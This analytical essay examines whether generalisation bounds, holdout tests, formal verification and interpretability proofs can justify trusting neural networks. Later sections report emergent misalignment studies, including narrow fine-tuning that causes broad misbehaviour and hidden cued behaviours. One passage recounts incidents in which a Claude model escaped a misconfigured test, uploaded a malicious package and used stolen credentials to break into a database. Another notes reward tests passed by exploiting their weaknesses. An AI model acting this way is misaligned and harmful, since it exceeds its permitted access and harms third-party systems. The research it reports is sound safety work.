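With 95 per cent confidence, the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of 4 per cent. The calculation does not use the number of weights, the architecture or the training method. The margin is wide enough to cover the worst case, a network that is wrong half the time. For an error near 4 per cent, the usual binomial calculation narrows the margin to about 0.4 points.

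Engineers often use held-out examples to choose among several networks, so the winner's score may be partly luck. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove a guarantee for this case that holds regardless of the networks' capacity or stability. In the simpler Hoeffding version, choosing among K candidates replaces ln(2/0.05) with ln(2K/0.05). The margin grows to 2.3 points for a thousand candidates and only 3.5 points for a billion.

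The list of candidates must not depend on the held-out photographs. If the search uses the test results along the way, K must be the number of networks the search could have reached. Thirty successive yes-or-no decisions could lead to about a billion networks, but even then the margin is 3.5 points.

Kawaguchi and colleagues conjecture that deep learning works partly because practitioners search for good models in this way. The same arithmetic limits how much the search can explain. If a thousand networks all guessed at random between cat and dog, the luckiest would probably score about 52 per cent on the 10,000 photographs. A score of 96 per cent therefore means that training was already producing good networks, and the test does not explain why.

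### What is left for a theorem to add

A theorem might save data by leaving every example free for training. Suppose the engineer has 10,000 photographs and holds out 2,000. Her margin is now 3 points. If error falls with more data at the rate Nagarajan and Kolter measured on MNIST, training on 8,000 photographs instead of 10,000 raises the error from 4 per cent to about 4.4. To beat the test, a bound would have to certify an error below about 7.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, which has five times as many training images, Bazinet and colleagues' compression and PAC-Bayes guarantees were much further from the measured error.

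Even when data are scarce, testing a neural network on held-out data gives a tighter guarantee than a compression bound does. If a hospital with records of only 50 patients with a rare disease held out 25 of them, it would get an upper limit about 24 percentage points above the observed error. A compression bound calculated from all 50 patients would match that margin only if the hospital had chosen its model from a list of 20 equally weighted candidates, drawn up in advance. A longer list gives a wider margin, and the list of candidates for a neural network is far longer.

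The engineer may also want to retrain the network on all her photographs after the test, but the certificate covers only the network she tested. Algorithmic stability could help by keeping the retrained network's performance close to that of the tested one.

Theorems have a clearer advantage before training. Engineers can test only a finished network, but they can apply the rules for starting weights and learning rates before building one. If each training run takes a minute, an engineer can try a thousand settings and keep the best, but if each run occupies a data centre for weeks, she has to rule out most settings some other way.

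Kawaguchi and colleagues point out a logical limit on what the usual theorems can explain. A theorem of the form "if training is stable, the generalization gap is small" does not imply that a small gap requires stability. They describe a procedure that returns an excellent network for one particular training set and a wildly different network for any other. The procedure can be arbitrarily unstable, yet the gap is small on that training set. Once the network, the training set and the source of new data are fixed, the gap is fixed too, and stability and capacity have no further effect on it.

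This doesn't make those properties irrelevant, because the engineer got her network from a training procedure, and the procedure's properties may explain why she got a good one. But she can't infer from a network's success that the conditions of any particular theorem hold.

### The argument that reliability is enough

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give a philosophical defence of relying on computations that nobody can follow. They wrote about computer simulations, and Durán has since extended the position to algorithms more broadly. They define a computation as opaque to a person who cannot access and check all the steps that justify its result. A network with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications for each input, which would take a person about 32 years to check at one per second.

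Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It rests on three premises:

- No human being can check every step of such a computation.
- A belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot follow the process.
- Researchers can establish that a computation is reliable by methods external to it.

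Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require someone to show that the process is reliable, since scientists care about such evidence. A researcher who relies on a checking procedure must have reasons for trusting that procedure too. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

They list four sources of evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself, and verification and validation stronger because these methods draw on mathematics.

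The third premise is harder to defend for neural networks. Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the equations behind it. A weather simulation has such equations, but nobody can write down a formula for the correct label of every photograph. The engineer can verify that her code multiplies correctly, but this does not show that a photograph the network labels "dog" contains a dog. She can still validate the network by comparing its outputs with the real world, as a holdout test does.

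In robustness analysis, researchers first check whether several different models give the same result, then look for the shared structure that produces it. The engineer can easily do the first step by training ten networks from different starting weights, although all ten may have learned the same mistake from the same photographs. The second step is a search for an explanation, so one of the reliabilists' sources of evidence requires some of the understanding that they say reliability makes unnecessary.

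An overall error rate can also hide rare but serious mistakes. Suppose a police face-recognition system is tested on 10,000 cases and never picks out an innocent person. We can then be 95 per cent confident that its rate of such mistakes is below about 3 in 10,000, but it could still pick out up to about 300 innocent people in a million searches. A reliabilist can reply that the police should test for this mistake separately and on many more cases, but then someone has to decide in advance which mistakes matter enough to test for.

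### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Some defenders of opaque medical AI argue from such cases that knowledge of causes in medicine is patchy, and that careful trials are often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain their results. In their view, insisting on an explanation can therefore deprive patients of something that works. They conclude that if an opaque network diagnoses more accurately than the alternatives, hospitals should use it for the task on which researchers have tested it.

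Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because removing as much breast tissue as possible seemed certain to make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

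The argument does not apply to every field. Structural engineers know the relevant causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and they are expected to do so. Deep learning is closer to medicine, since even the optimists agree that the theory is incomplete.

But the evidence for aspirin comes from randomised trials, which compare patients who receive a drug with similar patients who do not, and so show what would have happened without it. A holdout test measures only how often the network was right. The equivalent for a network would be a trial comparing patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors did not, and supporters of the argument do recommend trials against standard care. Aspirin also remains the same compound, whereas a retrained network is a new product that needs a new test.

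A network can predict accurately in tests and still be unsafe to use. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. Held-out records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. The network was right about who dies under current treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have put asthma patients in danger.

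Defenders of reliability answer that hospitals should use the network only for the question it was tested on. That is sound advice, but following it requires noticing that there are two questions, which here took knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

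### Understanding with a network, and understanding the network

Scientists often want to learn about the world from a model, not just get correct answers. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a network's opacity need not prevent this. One premise is that hidden details are often harmless. For example, a climate model may have to compute factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but a climate scientist doesn't need to know which of several methods the program uses.

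Her other premise comes from comparing three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One network identifies melanoma in photographs of skin. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence linking the appearance of a mole to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding.
- Deep Patient learned from the records of more than 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that diabetes tests are so routine that having had one reveals little. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
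- A third network used photographs from dating websites to guess whether people had described themselves as gay. Given five pictures of each person, it chose correctly between two men 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

Sullivan argues that the networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help people understand. She concludes that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, describes this view as commonly echoed.

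Sullivan's comparison is a good argument against treating accuracy as an explanation, since the researchers learned almost nothing about hormones from a model with 91 per cent accuracy, but it is a less convincing reason to stop trying to understand networks. A scientist can know what a factorial is without knowing how a program computes it, but nobody has that kind of knowledge of the function an image classifier should compute. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2^784 possible black-and-white pictures, or about 10^236, and people have labelled only a tiny share of them. Researchers have to learn something about the network to find out whether it has picked up the disease or the doctors' habits, so establishing the link depends partly on understanding the model.

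A generalisation bound would not make explanation unnecessary. The pneumonia network could have satisfied any such bound, because asthma patients went to intensive care in the new data as well as in the training data. For the same reason, algorithmic stability could not rule out a network that classified animals by the grass behind them.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel gives two reasons why a record of success is not enough. Many scientific explanations describe the parts of a system and how they interact, which inputs and outputs alone do not reveal. Researchers also need to see inside a system to find faults, since they often have no independent way to check its results. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where software keeps about 100 particle collisions out of the 600 million detected each second. Physicists have considered using neural networks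 for this selection. They have no labelled examples of an unknown particle to put in a holdout set, so an ordinary accuracy test would not show whether a network was discarding such particles.

Creel distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run. She recommends seeking whichever kind of transparency the task requires. Machine learning also involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one it produces. An engineer knows gradient descent completely, but she may know almost nothing about the rule her network uses to separate wolves from dogs. Proofs about architecture, learning rates or algorithmic stability add to what she knows about the design and the training, but they don't identify the rule the network learned.

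### What learning theory can justify

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that learning guarantees give an engineer a practical reason to choose a simple class of classifiers, as far as her knowledge of the problem allows. She wants assurance that the classifier with the lowest training error will be nearly the best in its class. She can have this for every possible source of data only if the class is simple enough to have a finite VC dimension, and the assurance is stronger when that dimension is smaller.

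The last condition matters because the assurance is relative to the class. If she considers only classifiers that look at a photograph's average brightness, she is assured of nearly the best brightness classifier, which will be hopeless at telling dogs from wolves. She cannot use learning theory to find out which classes contain a good classifier. Sterkenburg himself writes that the theory seems "simply not equipped" to explain how deep networks generalise, though he adds that its core components may well play a part in newer theories.

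In a sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg separates the guarantee that a classifier's training error is a good indication of its true error from the guarantee that the chosen classifier is close to the best available. A holdout test is an excellent substitute for the first guarantee, but it provides the second only for the networks that the engineer tested. If she picks the best of 1,000 networks, each measured to within 2.3 points, her choice is at most 4.6 points worse than the true best of them, but a design she never tried might be much better.

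He also warns against a common misreading. The 95 per cent describes the method before anyone draws the test photographs. Once the engineer has observed an error of 4 per cent, it does not follow that the true error has a 95 per cent probability of being close to 4 per cent. She needs a further argument to justify trusting the result, such as that a policy of trusting such results will mislead her at most one time in twenty. Theoretical bounds need the same argument, so this is no reason to prefer them to a test.

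### Which bound answers what-if questions

The working test of explanation asks which changes would have altered the result. The three kinds of bound give the engineer very different answers before she trains another network:

| Change | Holdout bound | Stability bound | Compression bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one training photograph | No answer | Loss on any photograph changes by at most ε | No answer |
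| Shuffle all the training labels | No answer | The same cap on the gap as before | No useful guarantee for a network that memorises them |
| Halve the learning rate | No answer | The cap on the gap halves, if the loss is convex | No answer |
| Add weights without lengthening the compressed file | No answer | Depends on how the slopes of the loss change | The same penalty as before |

The holdout bound depends only on the number of test photographs and the number of mistakes. The engineer can derive from it that more test photographs would narrow the margin, but that is a fact about her evidence, not her network. A reliabilist might reply that she can answer any other question by training and testing a second network, which is a good reply where training takes little compute. However, the results cover only the changes she has tried, and to predict the effects of other changes she needs a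 generalisation about how networks behave.

Algorithmic stability is by definition a claim about what would happen if the training set changed, but it is informative only for small changes. If replacing one photograph changes the loss by at most ε, replacing k photographs may change it by as much as kε. With ε = 0.001, replacing ten photographs changes the loss by at most 0.01, but replacing 1,000, a tenth of the training set, could change it by 1, the largest change possible. The engineer therefore can't derive from stability what shuffling all 10,000 labels would do.

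The stability bound does better on the learning rate. Its convex formula predicts an effect in the same direction as Hardt and colleagues found in their experiments, although it bounds only the generalization gap, not the test error.

With the compression bound, the engineer can work out the right answer about shuffled labels in advance, because random labels do not compress. She can also tell that extra weights make no difference if they don't make the file longer. For a new learning rate or architecture, however, she has to train the network and measure its file.

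Kawaguchi and colleagues' point about logic applies here too. A short description and a low training error are together enough for a network to succeed, but a network can succeed without a short description. Suppose someone alters a good network so that it gives a million random labels to pictures that no camera would ever take. Its shortest description grows by about a million bits, which makes the compression bound for 10,000 photographs vacuous, but its error on real photographs stays the same.

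Sullivan's idea of link uncertainty is useful for judging theorems as well as networks. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated. The model showed how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences. Researchers didn't find evidence that such preferences affect real cities until years later, and that evidence was limited.

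The stability theorems show how a network could do well on new data, but for large networks there is little evidence that training meets their conditions closely enough for the guarantee to be informative. The condition in a compression bound is easier to check, because researchers can compress the trained network and measure the result. But Qiu and colleagues calculated file lengths only for their student models, not for the teachers that learned from real text.

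## Whether the guarantees cover the behaviour people care about

Suppose the engineer had a tight compression bound for the network she sells. It would cap only the network's average error, and only on photographs from the same source as her training set. Nearly all generalisation bounds have these two limits, and so do holdout bounds. But her customers may care more about one kind of photograph, or send pictures unlike any she collected.

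### What an average leaves open

An overall error rate is a weighted average over kinds of photograph:

overall error = the sum, over all kinds, of (share of photographs × error on that kind)

None of the terms is negative, so the error on one kind can't exceed the overall error divided by that kind's share. If the engineer has proved that the overall error is at most 1 per cent, she knows this much about each kind:

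| Share of all photographs | Highest error the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% |

If 1 per cent of the photographs show animals at night, the network could get every one of them wrong without violating the guarantee.

She could test night photographs separately, but a test set of 10,000 would contain only about 100 of them, so the Hoeffding margin would be nearly 14 percentage points instead of 1.4. She would also have to think in advance of testing night photographs. Twenty yes-or-no properties, such as night, snow or a fence in front of the animal, give about a million combinations, and at least 99 per cent of them would be missing from her test set.

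Now let her customers take 30 per cent of their photographs at night. If all the errors were on night photographs, the error rate rises from 1 to 30 per cent, although the network hasn't changed. A theorem can cover a shift of known size:

new error ≤ w × old error

Here no photograph is more than w times as likely to come from the new source as from the old one, and in the example w is 30. The engineer will rarely know w. If customers start sending thermal images, which her old source never produced, w is infinite.

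Deploying a product can also change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, although the limit at 95 per cent confidence is about three in a million. But human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and then the figure no longer applies.

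Weighting mistakes by their severity makes the guarantee weaker. If the worst mistake counts as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, the loss ranges from 0 to 1,000. The Hoeffding margin for 10,000 photographs then grows from 0.014 to about 14 ordinary mistakes per photograph, which is too wide to be useful.

### Certified robustness

Some guarantees avoid the same-source assumption by dealing with one input at a time. Take a photograph for which the network's highest score exceeds every other score by at least m. Suppose also that the difference between any two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Moving the photograph by a distance r then changes each difference by at most Lr, so the label can't change as long as

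r < m / L

With m = 3 and L = 2, the label stays the same for any change to the photograph smaller than 1.5. The calculation works for any photograph, including one taken at night.

However, the distance is a poor match for what people would call a small change. Let each pixel's brightness run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The certificate covers turning two black pixels white, which moves the picture by √2, or about 1.41, but not turning three white, which moves it by about 1.73. It also doesn't cover shifting a white vertical line, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel. Few people would notice that shift, but it changes 40 pixels and moves the picture by about 6.3.

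The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. If the network labels a photograph of a husky as a wolf by a margin of 3, it will provably give the same wrong label to every slightly altered version of that photograph. To find out how often the certified labels are correct, the engineer needs labelled photographs from the source her customers use.

Bounds on L for a whole network tend to be far too large, as the experiments with Lipschitz training showed. Other verifiers pass an interval for each pixel through the trained network. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker describe their intervals over weights as a later development of such methods. Interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on one another. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the pixel minus itself is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds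 up from layer to layer, so a verifier may fail to certify a photograph whose label is safe.

### Bounds for reinforcement learning

Many language models now learn to solve problems by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) proves informative bounds for models with billions of weights trained this way.

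Such a model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as an extra input, drawn independently of the model. Once the prompt and the random numbers are fixed, so is the answer, and the usual proof for compression bounds applies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

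where m is the number of training prompts, k is the number of answers per prompt, and C is the size in bits of a file recording what training changed in the base model.

To keep C small, the team first trained a teacher, starting from the base model Qwen3.5-4B. A student then learned to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each of which the team rounded to one of five values. All four of the resulting files are under 1,000 bytes. The last column below follows from the formula at 95 per cent confidence, with an extra charge of about 2 points because the team measured accuracy on only 4,096 of the prompts:

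| Task | Training prompts | File size | Guaranteed accuracy falls below measured accuracy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's, so if the theorem's assumptions hold, the students can't merely have memorised their training prompts. One assumption is that the base model doesn't depend on the prompts. But many of the prompts come from public collections, and if Qwen3.5-4B was already trained on them, the proof doesn't apply in its current form.

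The bound covers the student model, which kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. A holdout test on 4,096 fresh prompts would give a margin of about 2 points for either model. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has compressed much larger models by the necessary amount without losing accuracy.

They offer a version for prompts from a different source, but it requires labelled problems from that source. It has no term for file size, so it is simply a holdout bound. Their results with it show that transfer can be uneven in ways nobody could have inferred from the bounds in the table. For the student trained on mathematics, the guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. For the student trained on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the base model's accuracy.

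The guarantee is also limited by what the reward measures. In the programming task, an answer counts as correct if it passes the tests supplied with the problem, even if it does so by exploiting a weakness in them. The theorem therefore guarantees a rate of passing tests, which doesn't ensure that the programs are good.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws. The models could then misbehave across a broad range of unrelated questions (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

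A generalisation bound for a model trained to write insecure code would apply to new coding requests from the same collection as the training requests. If the model writes insecure code as reliably for new requests as for those it was trained on, its generalisation gap is small, whether it is harmless or hostile in other conversations.

A short description does not rule out broad misbehaviour either. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause it. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix using only two lists of numbers, so it takes little space to describe and would add little to a compression bound.

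Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, when the models had almost finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier often prevented it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training quickly restores good behaviour, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length.

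Even a direct measurement of broad misbehaviour can hide differences between models if it is an average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets and separates eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in entirely different ways.

The effect of a training example also depends on the rest of the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that examples with little effect on their own can teach a model an unwanted behaviour when combined with harmless ones. The behaviour then appears mainly when a particular cue is present. Uniform algorithmic stability accounts for such combinations because its definition covers every possible training set. But a sensitivity measured on one training set may not hold on another, and checking each part of a dataset separately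 doesn't show that the whole dataset is safe.

### A test whose assumptions failed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

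A guarantee that assumed the tests were isolated would have stopped applying as soon as the isolation failed. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. The company calls it an open research problem to build evaluations that represent how a model will behave in use.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one transcript in 70 million, though most of the transcripts came from quite different tasks. A tester would need about 210 million independent runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in 70 million. But when an automated auditor steered a simulated version of the security task towards misbehaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. The two rates differ almost entirely because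 they are averaged over different inputs.

### Proofs about whole systems

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that tests can't give high assurance, because they assume that inputs in use will resemble inputs in testing. They conclude that developers should prove something about the consequences of a system's actions. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
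- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

In this proposal, the network inside the system can remain a black box. Proof replaces an understanding of the network, but it requires a good understanding of the world around the network.

The proposal is most convincing where engineers can write down what they want. If an AI system translates a program from one programming language to another, they can require the new program to do the same as the old one and lack certain security flaws. They can also specify that a self-driving car must avoid collisions, even though nobody can define correct recognition of a pedestrian in every image. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm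 depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. An easily measured substitute may track harm in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal and names Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson as its most substantial critics. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

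Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They give a simple example. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The verifier can't establish which value of ε is right. That requires evidence about the world, which may come from conditions that later change.

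Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. One commenter answered that physicists do have a complete formal account of the laws that govern everyday matter. Even if the commenter is right, those laws would not be enough, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

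People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could do this soundly for human psychology. If the model lets pedestrians do anything physically possible, it may be impossible to prove that a car is safe unless it is parked, but if the model excludes some behaviour, a pedestrian may do it anyway. Another commenter expected AI systems that prove theorems to make formal methods powerful and widely available. Easier proofs would help with verification, but they would not show whether the world model is accurate.

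The best reply to the critics is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. In Anthropic's tests, one of these assumptions would have been "no internet access". A valid proof based on it would not have prevented the break-ins, but engineers can monitor an explicit assumption while a system runs, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. After the incidents, Anthropic installed monitors that stop a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

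### Whether explanatory theories predict any better

Current theories of deep learning did little better at predicting these behaviours. The experts who were so surprised by emergent misalignment had access to those theories.

Some later explanations have made real predictions. Li and colleagues used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data. The further a prompt was from the data, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and datasets, whereas before fine-tuning it was close to zero. Changing the format of the data but not its content, such as by turning requests for advice into code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average.

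With this account, we can therefore answer some what-if questions that average-loss bounds don't address. Its predictions are less exact than the correlation suggests, because the team averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from each network's best layer. The distance ranks prompts but doesn't predict how badly a model will behave. It also doesn't explain why training on insecure code should produce malice rather than just more insecure code.

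A popular rival explanation is that the model has adopted an evil persona. Li and colleagues found that models instructed to act out such a persona showed no comparable decline with distance, which is evidence against the two being the same. Other researchers had identified a pattern of activations that seemed to be shared by misaligned models. When Li and colleagues identified this pattern in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model behaved worse. Rao and colleagues likewise found that internal signs proposed in earlier work did not consistently track misbehaviour.

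In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before fine-tuning to predict how safely it would answer each question afterwards. Their predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. But they fitted the predictor to the scores of models that had already been fine-tuned, so an engineer would have to fine-tune and test a model before using the predictor.

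Clarke and colleagues present a regression model as a simplified hypothesis. It reproduces the general pattern of their results but leaves out the optimiser, which made a large difference in their experiments.

Testing did not support Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents. In July it suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. Researchers then edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make the surroundings look more real and ran the model again from that point. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task, but has found no single root cause.

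It did find one change that reduced this kind of biased reasoning. Starting from a copy of Mythos 5 midway through training, researchers added a wider range of tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries. The average score for the biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse, was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training because it had little evidence at the time that they would help, and it had no theory from which to predict that they would.

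## Whether proving and understanding depend on each other

Most of the theorems so far cover many networks at once, so the people who proved them could ignore what any one network had learned. To prove something about the accuracy of one trained network, the prover has to account for what it learned. The prover can run the network on every possible input, which is rarely feasible, or look for regularities in the weights that make most of those runs unnecessary. If provers need such regularities to get a guarantee, then guarantees are not an alternative to understanding.

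In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on very small transformers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it implements. Lawrence Chan, who later sharply criticised generalisation bounds, led the writing of the paper.

### A network that finds the largest number

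Each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the network must output the largest. The team trained 151 transformers on this task from different random starting weights, each with one attention step and no feed-forward step. On average, they are right on 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

There are 64⁴ such sequences, or about 16.8 million. The brute-force proof runs the network on every one and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. With six numbers instead of four, there would be about 69 billion sequences. At the other extreme, an empty proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent.

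The team looked for proofs between these extremes. Each consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and an argument that this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so the team measured length in arithmetic operations. A network with random weights is rarely right, so the program could certify only a very low accuracy for it. DeepSeek's theorem about mixing matrices, by contrast, holds equally for trained and untrained networks.

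Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the networks attend to the largest number and copy it. The attention step gives each number in the sequence a share, and the shares add up to 1. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4 relative to the others. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, the 40 gets almost all of the attention. In the harder sequence 30, 29, 29, 29, the 30 gets about 53 per cent. Each number then raises the score of the matching answer in proportion to its share.

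### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The network gives its answer at the last position, so the last number in the sequence affects the answer differently from the others. One of the proofs uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so two different distractors together can do no more harm than the worse of them alone. If the network is right on 12, 40, 12, 25, on 7, 40, 7, 25 and on a few similar sequences, it must also be right on 12, 40, 7, 25. The program therefore only has to check about 87,000 combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. It also assumes the least favourable order for each combination, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because the networks hardly use the order.

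To shorten the proof further, the program has to consider parts of the calculation separately, instead of checking three numbers together, and assume the worst case for each part. This requires knowledge of the network's algorithm. For example, the network gives almost no attention to numbers far below the largest. The program can therefore assume that those numbers favour the wrong answer as strongly as any small number could, and often still show that the network is right.

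Assuming the worst about each part separately can waste a lot. Suppose the correct answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two parts, f and g. For one largest number, f is 5 and g is −4, give or take 0.1. For another, f is −4 and g is 5, again give or take 0.1. The lead is never below 0.9, but adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives −8.1. If the program first adds the average of g for each largest number to f, it gets 1 in both cases, and subtracting the remaining 0.1 gives the correct 0.9. This trick works when g depends mainly on a number that it shares with f, which the team knew from studying the weights. It doubled the accuracy that the short proof could certify:

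| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking combinations of three numbers takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than 5 percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of sixteen loses 25 more points.

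The team also counted how many separate values someone who accepts a proof's assumptions would still have to look up to know a network's behaviour. For brute force the count is about a billion, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each sequence. For the other proofs in the table it is about 8,000 to 16,000. Shorter proofs generally left fewer values unexplained.

The quality of the explanation also affected the accuracy bound. Some of the short proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. When a network's weights matched that description more closely, a proof of the same length certified a higher accuracy. In the clearest case, how closely they matched accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bound.

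These proofs make poor certificates, since a holdout test on 10,000 random sequences would give a tighter bound than any of the shortened proofs. The bounds are more useful for grading explanations, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method. Someone proposes an account of how a network works, and a program turns it into a bound. The tightness of the bound measures how accurate the account is, and the amount of computation the proof requires measures how simple it is. Gross and colleagues concede that their own proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. They had already worked out the algorithm by standard methods.

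### Errors without a pattern

The greatest obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. The product of several matrices determines how much attention each number gets. Replacing that product with its single strongest pattern causes only a small error. To save more computation, the team tried replacing each matrix before multiplying, and the error in each was also small. But the program calculated its limit on the total error as if these errors combined in the worst possible way. That limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy worthless.

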